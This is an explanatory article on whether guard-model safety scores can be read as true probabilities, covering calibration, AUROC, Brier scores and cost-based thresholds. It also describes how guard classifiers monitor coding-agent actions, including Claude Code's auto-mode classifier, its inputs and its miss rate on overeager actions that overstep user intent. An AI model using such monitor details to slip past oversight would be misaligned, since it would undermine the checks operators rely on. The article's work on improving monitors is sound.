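# Calibration of Guard Model Scores: When P(unsafe) Can Be Read as a True Probability

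## What a guard model's score is and what calibration means

A guard model is a classifier that judges whether a piece of text, or an action an AI system is about to take, is unsafe. Developers run it alongside another system, such as a chatbot, and use its verdict to decide whether a message goes through. Most guard models are language models trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. A guard model can also produce a number between 0 and 1, written P(unsafe), which looks like the probability that the text or action is unsafe.

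A company can use a guard model's score without treating it as a probability, for example by blocking everything above 0.5. But a score of 0.2 can be read as a one-in-five chance of being unsafe only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the cases that score 0.2 are actually unsafe.

### Where the guard model sits

Much of the later work follows the design of Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which splits moderation into two tasks. In prompt classification, the guard model classifies what the user has written. In response classification, it classifies the chatbot's answer, given the conversation that led to it. One model does both, and only the wording of its instructions changes. The tasks are separate because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them, so an alarming question can still get a harmless answer. The instructions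 also list forbidden categories, such as criminal planning, and the model is supposed to use only that list to classify the text.

Some guard models check prompts before they reach the chatbot. *SEALGuard* (2025), built for Southeast Asian languages, blocks unsafe prompts at this stage.

Guard models can also check the actions of an agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools to run commands, edit files or send requests to other services. *StepGuard* (2026) lists what a guard model needs to read before an agent acts: the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the earlier actions and their results, and the proposed action. A commercial example is the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier takes over the approvals that users used to click through, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier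 receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tools' output, since either could mislead it into a bad decision. Its first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token, and its second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flags. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that auto mode is now the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

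### From logits to P(unsafe)

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which serve as the probabilities of the next token. *SEALGuard* has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, nearly all of which are irrelevant to a verdict, so developers train a guard model to begin its answer with one of two label tokens. In Llama Guard these are "safe" and "unsafe". Each is a single token, so the score comes directly from the first position of the answer.

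The usual recipe, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out for guard models in general, keeps the logits of the label tokens, throws away all the others and applies the softmax to what is left. Call the logit for "unsafe" u and the logit for "safe" s. Then

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u)).

The second form shows that the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. *PSRT* (2025) uses this fact in a proof about guard models that reason before they answer.

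Suppose u is 14 and s is 13. The gap is 1, e^1 is about 2.718, and P(unsafe) is 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.731. Logits of 4 and 3 would give the same score. The sample code in Google's *ShieldGemma model card* also prints 0.731 when it checks the prompt "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" against a harassment policy. The ShieldGemma family of guard models uses the labels "Yes" and "No", so this score corresponds to a gap of 1 between the logits for those labels.

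Discarding the other tokens loses information about how much probability the model gave to "unsafe" and "safe" combined. The score is 0.731 if the model gave them 54.4% and 20.0% in the full vocabulary. It is also 0.731 if the model gave them 0.544% and 0.200%, with almost all the probability on tokens that aren't verdicts.

Developers also compute the score in different ways. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) takes the 20 most probable tokens, adds up the probabilities of every spelling of "Yes" and of every spelling of "No", and normalises the two sums. *ShieldGemma* (2024) uses a formula with two settings: a temperature T, which divides the log-probabilities, and a constant α, which pulls the result towards one half. Google's evaluation used T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the plain softmax. Changing these settings changes the score even when the model and the case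 stay the same. Setting T to 2 would turn 0.731 into 0.622. Keeping T at 1 and setting α to 0.1 would give 0.682 for the model that put 54.4% and 20.0% on its labels.

A guard model's score depends on the wording of its instructions as well as on the model. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) put the same safety question in 15 different wordings to seven general models that read images and text, none of them trained guard models. For a given input, P(unsafe) varied across the wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. Evidence about scores under one wording therefore doesn't automatically carry over to another. The variation doesn't by itself prove that any one wording is miscalibrated, because two scorers can disagree about single cases and still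 both match the observed frequencies.

The softmax returns two positive numbers that sum to 1 for any two logits, even random ones, so a score of 0.731 doesn't by itself mean that 73.1% of cases with that score are unsafe. Training on labelled examples may well bring the scores close to the actual frequencies, but the only way to check is to count how many cases with a given score were unsafe.

### What calibration requires

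A guard model is calibrated if

P(unsafe outcome | score = p) = p, for every p that occurs.

The bar means "given that". Among all cases that received the score p, the share that is unsafe must equal p. This condition applies to each score separately.

Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions, a guard model scores each one, and reviewers later determine which were unsafe. This guard model gives only three different scores, though real ones give many.

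| P(unsafe) | Actions | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 210 | 790 |

Ten in 500 is 2%, 60 in 300 is 20% and 140 in 200 is 70%, so the guard model is calibrated on these actions.

Someone who knows that the guard model is calibrated, but hasn't seen the reviewers' results, may expect about 60 of the 300 actions that scored 0.2 to be unsafe. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the count in a fresh batch of 300 would have a standard deviation of roughly 7, so 53 or 67 would not be surprising. The score doesn't identify which actions are unsafe, since a harmless file rename and the deletion of a shared database may both score 0.2. Each action is either safe or unsafe once the reviewers have decided, and the 0.2 describes the group. It is harder to say what the score could mean for a single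 action.

A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with each group's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of the group that was unsafe on the vertical axis. The group above has an average score of 0.2 and an unsafe share of 60/300 = 0.2, so it lies on the diagonal, where score and frequency are equal.

```
share unsafe
1.0 |                              .
0.9 |                           .
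0.8 |                        .
0.7 |                     O
0.6 |                  .
0.5 |               .
0.4 |            .
0.3 |      X  .
0.2 |      O
0.1 |   .
0.0 |O
    +-------------------------------
     0    0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8   1.0
              average score
```

The circles are the three groups (the lowest, at 0.02, is almost in the corner). The X marks where the middle group would be if 90 of its 300 actions had been unsafe. A group above the diagonal had more unsafe actions than its scores indicate, and a group below it had fewer. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal.

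Scores can add up to the right total and still be miscalibrated. The 1,000 scores here add up to 210, which is the number of unsafe actions. But suppose the reviewers had found 100 unsafe actions among the 300 scored 0.2 and 100 among the 200 scored 0.7. The total would still be 210, but a third of the first group and half of the second would be unsafe.

Combining scores can also spoil calibration. Some moderation tools give one score per type of harm, and Inan and colleagues take the highest as the overall score when they compare such tools with their own. *ShieldGemma* does the same across its harm types. Suppose 300 messages all score 0.2 for harassment and 0.2 for hate speech, and 60 of them contain harassment and 60 contain hate speech. If the same 60 messages contain both, 20% of the 300 are unsafe, which matches the overall score of 0.2. If they are different messages, 40% are unsafe,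 but the overall score is still 0.2.

Calibration is also different from ranking, which means scoring unsafe cases above safe ones. AUROC measures how well a model ranks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) warns that a guard model can rank unsafe examples well and still assign them poorly calibrated probabilities.

### P(unsafe) and confidence

Many studies of guard models report confidence rather than P(unsafe). Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the label it chose. With two labels, it is the larger of P(unsafe) and 1 − P(unsafe), so it never falls below 0.5. An action with P(unsafe) = 0.2 gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.8, and one with P(unsafe) = 0.02 gets the same label with a confidence of 0.98. High confidence can therefore mean that the model gave the action a very low probability of being unsafe.

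Liu and colleagues define calibration in terms of confidence, so that a share p of the predictions made with confidence p should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of its predictions that are correct. The guard model in the example is also calibrated by this definition. It labels the 300 middle actions "safe" with confidence 0.8 and is right about 240 of them.

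A guard model with calibrated P(unsafe) always has calibrated confidence, but a model can have calibrated confidence without calibrated P(unsafe), because confidence groups low scores with high ones. Suppose a guard model scores 300 actions at 0.2, of which 90 are unsafe, and another 300 at 0.8, of which 270 are unsafe. Its confidence is 0.8 throughout, since a score of 0.2 means it is 80% confident that the action is safe. It is right about 210 actions in the lower group and 270 in the upper one, or 80% of the 600, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Yet 30% of the actions scored 0.2 and 90% of those scored 0.8 are unsafe, so P(unsafe) understates the risk in both groups.

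### Base rate, threshold and the two kinds of error

The base rate is the share of cases in a population that are unsafe. For the 1,000 actions it is 210/1,000, or 21%. It depends on the population, not the guard model, so another agent, or the same agent on easier work, would have a different base rate.

An operator picks a threshold and either blocks every case that scores above it or sends those cases to review. Padhi and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to whoever deploys their model, since it depends on the use. At a given threshold, the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the guard model flags, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it fails to flag.

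| Threshold | Actions flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 of 790 (7.6%) | 70 of 210 (33.3%) |
| 0.1 | 500 | 300 of 790 (38.0%) | 10 of 210 (4.8%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 also stops the 300 actions that scored 0.2, of which 60 are unsafe and 240 are safe.

The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged actions that are safe. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard model flags 200 actions, of which 60 are safe, so 30% of the flagged actions are safe. The false alarm rate is only 7.6% because it divides those 60 by the number of all safe actions. Calculating the share from the false alarm rate also requires the base rate and the miss rate.

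Published error rates often come without a base rate. Anthropic reports that the full auto-mode classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and lets through 17% of dangerous ones in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted. The first figure comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the second comes from 52 overeager actions that Anthropic picked out of real sessions. Because the two sets were collected separately, readers can't use these rates to work out how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use or what share of the blocked actions were dangerous.

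## Why good calibration and good ranking are different

A guard model can rank unsafe actions above safe ones very well even when its scores are far from the actual frequencies of unsafe actions. Its scores can also match those frequencies exactly without helping anyone tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. Both claims follow from the definitions, and the 1,000 actions with scores of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 show both.

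### Computing AUROC

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unsafe cases that the guard model flags against the share of safe cases that it flags, at every possible threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 66.7% of the unsafe actions and 7.6% of the safe ones, which gives one point on the curve. At 0.1, it flags 95.2% and 38.0%, which gives another. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with a tie counting as half. AUROC can therefore be calculated by comparing pairs, without choosing any thresholds.

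The 210 unsafe and 790 safe actions form 210 × 790 = 165,900 pairs. Each pair counts as 1 if the unsafe action scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise.

| Unsafe actions | Safe actions scoring lower | Safe actions with the same score | Total for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 at 0.7 | 730 | 60 | 140 × (730 + 30) = 106,400 |
| 60 at 0.2 | 490 | 240 | 60 × (490 + 120) = 36,600 |
| 10 at 0.02 | 0 | 490 | 10 × (0 + 245) = 2,450 |
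| All 210 | | | 145,450 |

The AUROC is 145,450 / 165,900, or 0.877. Perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.5.

### The same ranking with the wrong numbers

If the scores 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 are replaced by 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, the order of the three groups stays the same, so every pair counts as before and the AUROC is still 0.877. But someone who read 0.60 as a probability would expect 300 unsafe actions among the 500 in the lowest group, and there are only 10. The gaps between score and frequency are now 0.58, 0.70 and 0.29. Weighted by group size, they average 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.558, up from 0.

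The same thing happens with any strictly increasing transformation, meaning a function h for which a > b always implies h(a) > h(b). An unsafe action that outscored a safe one still does afterwards, and tied actions stay tied. Each pair therefore contributes the same amount as before, so AUROC can't change. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, conclude from this property that the ROC curve measures only how well a forecast separates the two outcomes, not calibration.

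Any strictly increasing transformation h that changes even one of the scores a calibrated guard model gives will spoil its calibration. The actions that now score h(p) are the ones that used to score p, so a share p of them is unsafe, and the new score is right only if h(p) = p.

For example, raising a guard model's temperature T from 1 to 2 moves every score except 0.5 closer to 0.5 without changing their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But at most one of the two versions can be calibrated, unless every score is 0.5. Temperature scaling adjusts T to improve calibration without changing the ranking.

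The same proof limits what recalibration can do. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on adjusting imperfect estimates, points out that a strictly increasing recalibration can't repair poor ranking. That takes retraining, new inputs or a different model. The word "strictly" matters because a mapping that gives two different scores the same new value creates ties. Suppose a developer merges the two lower groups and gives all 800 actions the score 0.0875, the share that is unsafe (70 of 800). The scores are still calibrated, but the AUROC drops to 0.795 because they no longer separate the actions with a 2% risk from those with a 20% risk.

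### Perfect calibration without any ranking

A guard model could also give every action the score 0.21, the base rate. All the actions then fall into one group, 21% of which is unsafe, so the calibration is perfect. But all 165,900 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold blocks either everything or nothing.

A weather forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated, but Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that few people would call such a forecast informative. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe these forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, or concentration of the predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, scores are sharp when they are close to 0 or 1.

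The constant score of 0.21 is calibrated only when 21% of the agent's actions are unsafe. If the same agent moved to easier work in which 5% of its actions were unsafe, the score would be more than four times too high.

### What a calibrated score reveals about ranking

Neither good calibration nor good ranking implies the other. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls them "fully orthogonal" and gives the example of a model that scores every negative case just below 0.5 and every positive case just above it. This model ranks cases perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. The two properties aren't independent in every sense, though, because the distribution of a calibrated model's scores determines its AUROC.

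In a calibrated group, the score gives the share of unsafe actions without anyone looking at the labels, so the scores alone supply all the counts in the pair calculation. Write w_k for the share of cases with score p_k, and b for the base rate, which under calibration is the average score. Then

AUROC = [ Σ w_j p_j · w_k (1 − p_k), over all j and k with p_j > p_k, + ½ Σ w_k² p_k (1 − p_k) ] / [ b (1 − b) ].

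The first sum covers the pairs in which the unsafe action scores higher, and the second covers the ties. For 500 actions scored 0.02, 300 scored 0.2 and 200 scored 0.7, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.877. A calibrated guard model with a higher AUROC on the same actions would have to assign different scores.

The formula can also expose miscalibration. If the scores 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 were calibrated, there would be 768 unsafe actions and the AUROC would be 0.751. The labeled data has 210 unsafe actions and the measured AUROC is 0.877, so the scores can't be calibrated. A match between the implied and measured AUROC would not prove that the scores are calibrated. For a guard model that scored every action 0.5, both would be 0.5, but the model would still be badly miscalibrated on a population in which 21% of actions are unsafe.

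### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower value is better. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the probabilities themselves as well as their order.

Suppose an action has a true probability q of being unsafe and the guard model gives it the score p. The expected Brier score is

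q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q. So only the true probability has the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back to at least 1952 and the term to a 1968 paper on weather forecasting.

Some reasonable-looking measures lack this property. One is the average absolute difference between p and y. For an action with a 20% chance of being unsafe, a score of 0.2 has an expected difference of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, while a score of 0 has an expected difference of only 0.2. Choosing between guard models on this measure would therefore favour those that round every small risk down to zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all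 scores on the same side of the threshold alike. For an unsafe action, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count as equally good.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines a measure of calibration with a measure of how well the scores separate cases. The derivation takes a few lines. Let group k contain a share w_k of the cases, all with the score p_k, and let f_k be the share of the group that is unsafe. By the same algebra as above, the average Brier score within the group is (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaging over the groups gives

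Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k).

The f_k average out to the base rate b, so the last sum equals b − Σ w_k f_k². The variance of the f_k around b is Σ w_k (f_k − b)² = Σ w_k f_k² − b². Substituting one into the other gives Murphy's formula:

Brier = Σ w_k (p_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k (f_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The Brier score has three terms when cases are grouped by score. The first is miscalibration, the average squared gap between a group's score and the share of its cases that are unsafe. The second is resolution, which is large when that share varies widely between groups, and it lowers the Brier score. The third is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on how common unsafe cases are overall.

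For the 1,000 actions, base-rate uncertainty is 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659. The three groups have a resolution of 0.5 × (0.02 − 0.21)² + 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.21)² + 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.21)² = 0.0661. The middle group adds almost nothing to resolution because its frequency is close to the base rate. With the scores 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, miscalibration is 0.5 × 0.58² + 0.3 × 0.70² + 0.2 × 0.29² = 0.3320.

| Scores | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
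|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.2, 0.7 | 0 | 0.0661 | 0.1659 | 0.0998 | 0.877 |
| 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.3320 | 0.0661 | 0.1659 | 0.4318 | 0.877 |
| 0.21 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.1659 | 0.1659 | 0.5 |

The constant score has a much better Brier score than the inflated ones, even though it can't rank anything. The inflated model is still the better choice if its scores can be recalibrated, because replacing 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 with the observed frequencies lowers its Brier score to 0.0998.

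Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms are differences between Brier scores like those in the table. Miscalibration is the Brier score of the original scores minus that of the recalibrated scores, here 0.4318 − 0.0998. Resolution is the Brier score of the constant base rate minus that of the recalibrated scores, here 0.1659 − 0.0998. Siegert also warns that the terms of Murphy's formula generally don't add up exactly when a group contains several different scores and the calculation uses their average. This is usually the case with real guard models, which rarely give two cases the same score.

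### Why a low Brier score doesn't prove calibration

Suppose only 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe and a guard model scores every action 0.05, five times the true rate. Miscalibration is (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 and base-rate uncertainty is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which add up to a Brier score of 0.0115. The perfectly calibrated guard model in the table has a Brier score of 0.0998, almost nine times as high, because many more of the actions it scores are unsafe.

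*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) demonstrates the same problem with simulations based on American health data. Hoessly treated the probabilities from a model of osteoporosis and a model of smoking as the truth and simulated outcomes from them. Osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high for everyone had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect smoking predictions had a median of 0.168. About 7% of the people in the data had osteoporosis and 26% smoked.

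Comparing guard models on the same cases removes this problem, but a lower Brier score can still come from better resolution rather than better calibration. If the three groups get scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, each score is 0.08 or 0.1 too high. These errors add 0.0082 to the Brier score, bringing it to 0.1080. The constant score is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is much higher, at 0.1659.

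The Brier score also gives little weight to errors that matter a great deal for rare dangers. A score that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, whether it is too high or too low. Hoessly discusses an event with a 10% chance of happening. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. An operator worried about deleted databases might well prefer the 25% forecast. The Brier score is still proper, because a forecast of 10% would beat both.

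### Training on log loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, and for language models this is usually log loss, also known as cross-entropy. For a guard model's score p it is −ln p if the case is unsafe and −ln(1 − p) if it is safe. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the expected log loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at p = q, so log loss is strictly proper too. Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three kinds of term as the Brier score. For the 1,000 actions, the average log loss is 0.321 for the calibrated scores, 0.514 for the constant score and 1.291 for the inflated scores.

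Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the guard model gave the lowest group a score of 0.001 instead of 0.02, its Brier score within the group would rise by less than 0.0004, but its log loss would rise by 0.041. A score of exactly 0 for a case that turns out to be unsafe gives an infinite log loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues report an example from solar flare forecasting, in which one forecaster had an infinite average log loss but an unremarkable Brier score.

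The argument holds even though a guard model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary. If the two label tokens together have probability m, the loss on the correct label is −ln m plus the log loss of the normalised score. For the model that put 54.4% on "unsafe" and 20.0% on "safe", the loss on an unsafe case is 0.609, of which 0.296 comes from the probability on other tokens and 0.313 from the normalised score of 0.731. Minimising the total loss favours a normalised score equal to the true probability.

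The true probabilities minimise the expected loss over all possible models, but no real training run searches them all. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) works out what calibration requires when the search is limited. It first shows that scores are perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of them lowers the expected value of a strictly proper loss. If a group with the score 0.60 is 2% unsafe, changing the score to 0.02 lowers the loss. If each group's score already equals its frequency of unsafe content, changing any score raises the loss. A guard model can meet this condition without being accurate, as the constant score of 0.21 shows.

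Real networks can't be expected to produce every remapping, including those that jump abruptly between neighbouring scores. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also prove a version for gradual remappings, in which the adjustment changes no faster than the score. To measure calibration error, they weight each prediction's error (outcome minus score) by a similarly gradual function of the score, then take the largest average that any such function gives. The square of this calibration error is at most the reduction in squared loss that a gradual remapping could achieve. For example, if no gradual remapping could lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

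So training on a proper loss gives good calibration if the model can represent these remappings, if training finds the ones that help, and if lowering the loss on the training examples also lowers it on new cases. Logistic regression, a simple model that fits a single S-shaped curve, can fail the first condition. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, the true probability is 0 for low values of the input, 0.5 in the middle and 1 for high values. No S-shaped curve can match these steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated, even though the model could also fit a flat line at 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated.

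A large network could represent a simple remapping with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to have already learned any simple remapping that would lower the loss. They present this argument as heuristic, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. They do prove that an idealised kind of training, which finds the lowest possible sum of the loss and a complexity penalty, gives calibrated models. The proof requires that the model family allows the remappings and that adding them increases the penalty only mildly.

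A large fine-tuned guard model is more likely to lose calibration between its training examples and new cases. Suppose a model labels all its training examples correctly and, for simplicity, has the same confidence in every answer. At a confidence of 0.9, its training loss is 0.105. Increasing the gap between the two logits to 5 raises the confidence to 0.993 and cuts the training loss to 0.007, so further training keeps widening the gap. If the model is right about only 90% of new cases, the same increase in confidence raises its loss on them from 0.325 to 0.507 and makes it overconfident.

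Błasiok and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly and were poorly calibrated. They say that models trained on enormous datasets, such as language models that see each training example only once, come closer to the theory. Fine-tuning a guard model usually involves far fewer examples than the original training, and a large model may be able to memorise many of them. The guard model may therefore be poorly calibrated even if the underlying language model is well calibrated.

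### What has to come from data

The proofs also apply to future guard models, and no benchmark result could overturn them. They show that neither an AUROC of 0.99 nor training with log loss guarantees that a score of 0.2 means a 20% risk.

Someone who has a guard model's weights and its scores for 1,000 new actions, but no labels, can calculate that the AUROC would be 0.877 and the Brier score 0.0998 if the scores were calibrated. But they can't calculate how many of the 300 actions scored 0.2 are unsafe. The number could be 60, 20 or 150, depending on what the agent did. The theorem about remappings has the same limitation, because testing whether a remapping would lower the loss on new cases requires new cases with known outcomes.

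## What decisions a true probability supports

Checking whether a guard model is calibrated requires labelled cases, which are expensive, but it is worthwhile when an operator wants to calculate with the scores. Multiplying a calibrated score by the loss an unsafe case would cause gives the expected loss, and adding calibrated scores together gives the expected number of unsafe cases. Neither calculation works with scores that only rank cases correctly.

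### The cheapest threshold

Blocking a safe action has a cost, such as lost work, and so does allowing an unsafe one. Call these costs C_false-alarm and C_miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an action has a probability p of being unsafe, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_false-alarm on average and allowing it costs p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false-alarm, which rearranges to

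p > C_false-alarm / (C_false-alarm + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for classifiers in general. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. An action scored 0.2 then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if the operator allows it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if the operator blocks it, so blocking is better even though the action is probably safe. Elkan notes that a bank can likewise be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

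If each miss counts as much as nine false alarms, a threshold of 0.1 on the 1,000 actions with calibrated scores of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7 produces 300 false alarms and 10 misses, for a total loss of 300 + 90 = 390. A threshold of 0.5 produces 60 false alarms and 70 misses, for a loss of 690. With the inflated scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 would block every action, for a loss of 790.

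The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so $10 and $90 give the same threshold as 1 and 9. When correct decisions also have costs, C_false-alarm becomes the cost of blocking a safe action minus the cost of allowing it, and C_miss becomes the cost of allowing an unsafe action minus the cost of blocking it. With costs of 1 and 9, adding 0.5 in staff time to every block makes these differences 1.5 and 8.5 and raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.15. The formula doesn't include the base rate because a calibrated score already reflects it, although a change in the base rate can make the score miscalibrated.

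### Adding scores to count unsafe cases

Adding up calibrated scores gives an estimate of how many actions are unsafe, because an action with a 20% chance of being unsafe adds 0.2 to the expected number. The calibrated scores of the 1,000 actions add up to the true count of 210, while the inflated scores add up to 768. The number of flagged actions isn't a reliable estimate because it changes with the threshold, from 200 at 0.5 to 500 at 0.1.

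Expected values add up even when the actions influence one another, but the uncertainty around the total depends on that influence. The count has a standard deviation of about 10 if the 1,000 outcomes are independent, and it can be much larger if unsafe actions come in clusters.

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, tested this way of counting on simulated data. In a set of 20,000 items, 20% of them positive, adding up a strong classifier's raw scores gave an estimate of 39.68%. They then labelled up to 2,000 items, fitted an S-shaped recalibration curve to them and added up the adjusted scores, which gave 20.40%. The curve worked less well on a second set, in which 60% of the items were positive, giving 52.63% for the strong classifier and only 23.91% for a weak one. In another pair of simulations, the relation between score and frequency stayed the same between sets, and the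 estimates were close for both classifiers (58.16% against a true 59.72%, and 33.32% against 33.38%).

The method is useful because one labelled sample can serve for many later counts. Wu and Resnick labelled comments from August 2021 and used them to estimate how common toxic comments on news topics were in each week of 2022. The estimates were 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. They depend on the assumption that what Wu and Resnick carried over from the 2021 sample still held a year later.

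Pinterest avoids that assumption by labelling new items every day, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It samples items with high risk scores more often, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. However, errors by the language model that labels the items do bias it. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false.

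### The risk of a whole sequence

Suppose an agent takes ten actions in a session and each scores 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, the expected number of unsafe actions is 2. The chance of at least one unsafe action can be calculated as 1 − 0.8^10, or 89.3%, only if the outcomes are independent given everything the guard model received as input, which calibration doesn't guarantee.

| How unsafe actions are spread over sessions | Expected number per session | Chance of at least one |
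|---|---|---|
| Every action has an independent 20% risk | 2 | 89.3% |
| Half the sessions have an independent 40% risk per action, the others none | 2 | 49.7% |
| A fifth of the sessions have ten unsafe actions, the others none | 2 | 20% |

A score of 0.2 is calibrated in every row, because 20% of the actions are unsafe. The last two rows are plausible for coding agents, since one misread request can make a whole series of file deletions unsafe.

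The probability that every action in a session is safe is the product of each action's probability of being safe given that all the earlier ones were safe. A guard model's input may include the earlier actions, but it doesn't include a reviewer's verdict on them, so its scores aren't these conditional probabilities. The scores still give limits, because the chance of at least one unsafe action is at least the largest single probability of an unsafe action and at most the sum of those probabilities. For ten actions with a 2% risk each, it lies between 2% and 20%. An operator who needs a more exact figure could have the guard model score whole sessions and check such scores against known outcomes in other sessions.

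### Whether good ranking is enough

Most operators only want to block some actions and allow the rest. They could take a guard model that ranks unsafe actions above safe ones, run it on labelled cases and adjust the threshold until the false alarm rate is acceptable. The scores would not need to be true probabilities for this.

Elkan gives similar advice for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of a case as independent within each class. Their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but their ranking tends to be right, so he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, used decision trees on 12 datasets to compare a threshold tuned on training data with one set by Elkan's formula. The tuned threshold led to lower costs on nine datasets and tied on one. However, they applied the formula to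 the trees' own probability estimates, which Elkan had already warned need adjusting. The result is therefore good evidence against using the formula on unchecked scores, but little evidence of how it performs on calibrated ones.

With one population and one cost ratio, the objection is right. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.90 on the inflated scores blocks the same 500 actions as a threshold of 0.1 on the calibrated scores, at the same cost of 390. But the operator has to tune the threshold for cost, because an arbitrary limit on false alarms can raise the cost. With a limit of 10%, for example, the operator could block only the top group, at a cost of 690. Tuning for cost amounts to finding the score above which more than 10% of cases are unsafe, so it calibrates the guard model at that one point.

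Calibration at a single threshold isn't enough when costs vary from action to action. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above 2.1%.

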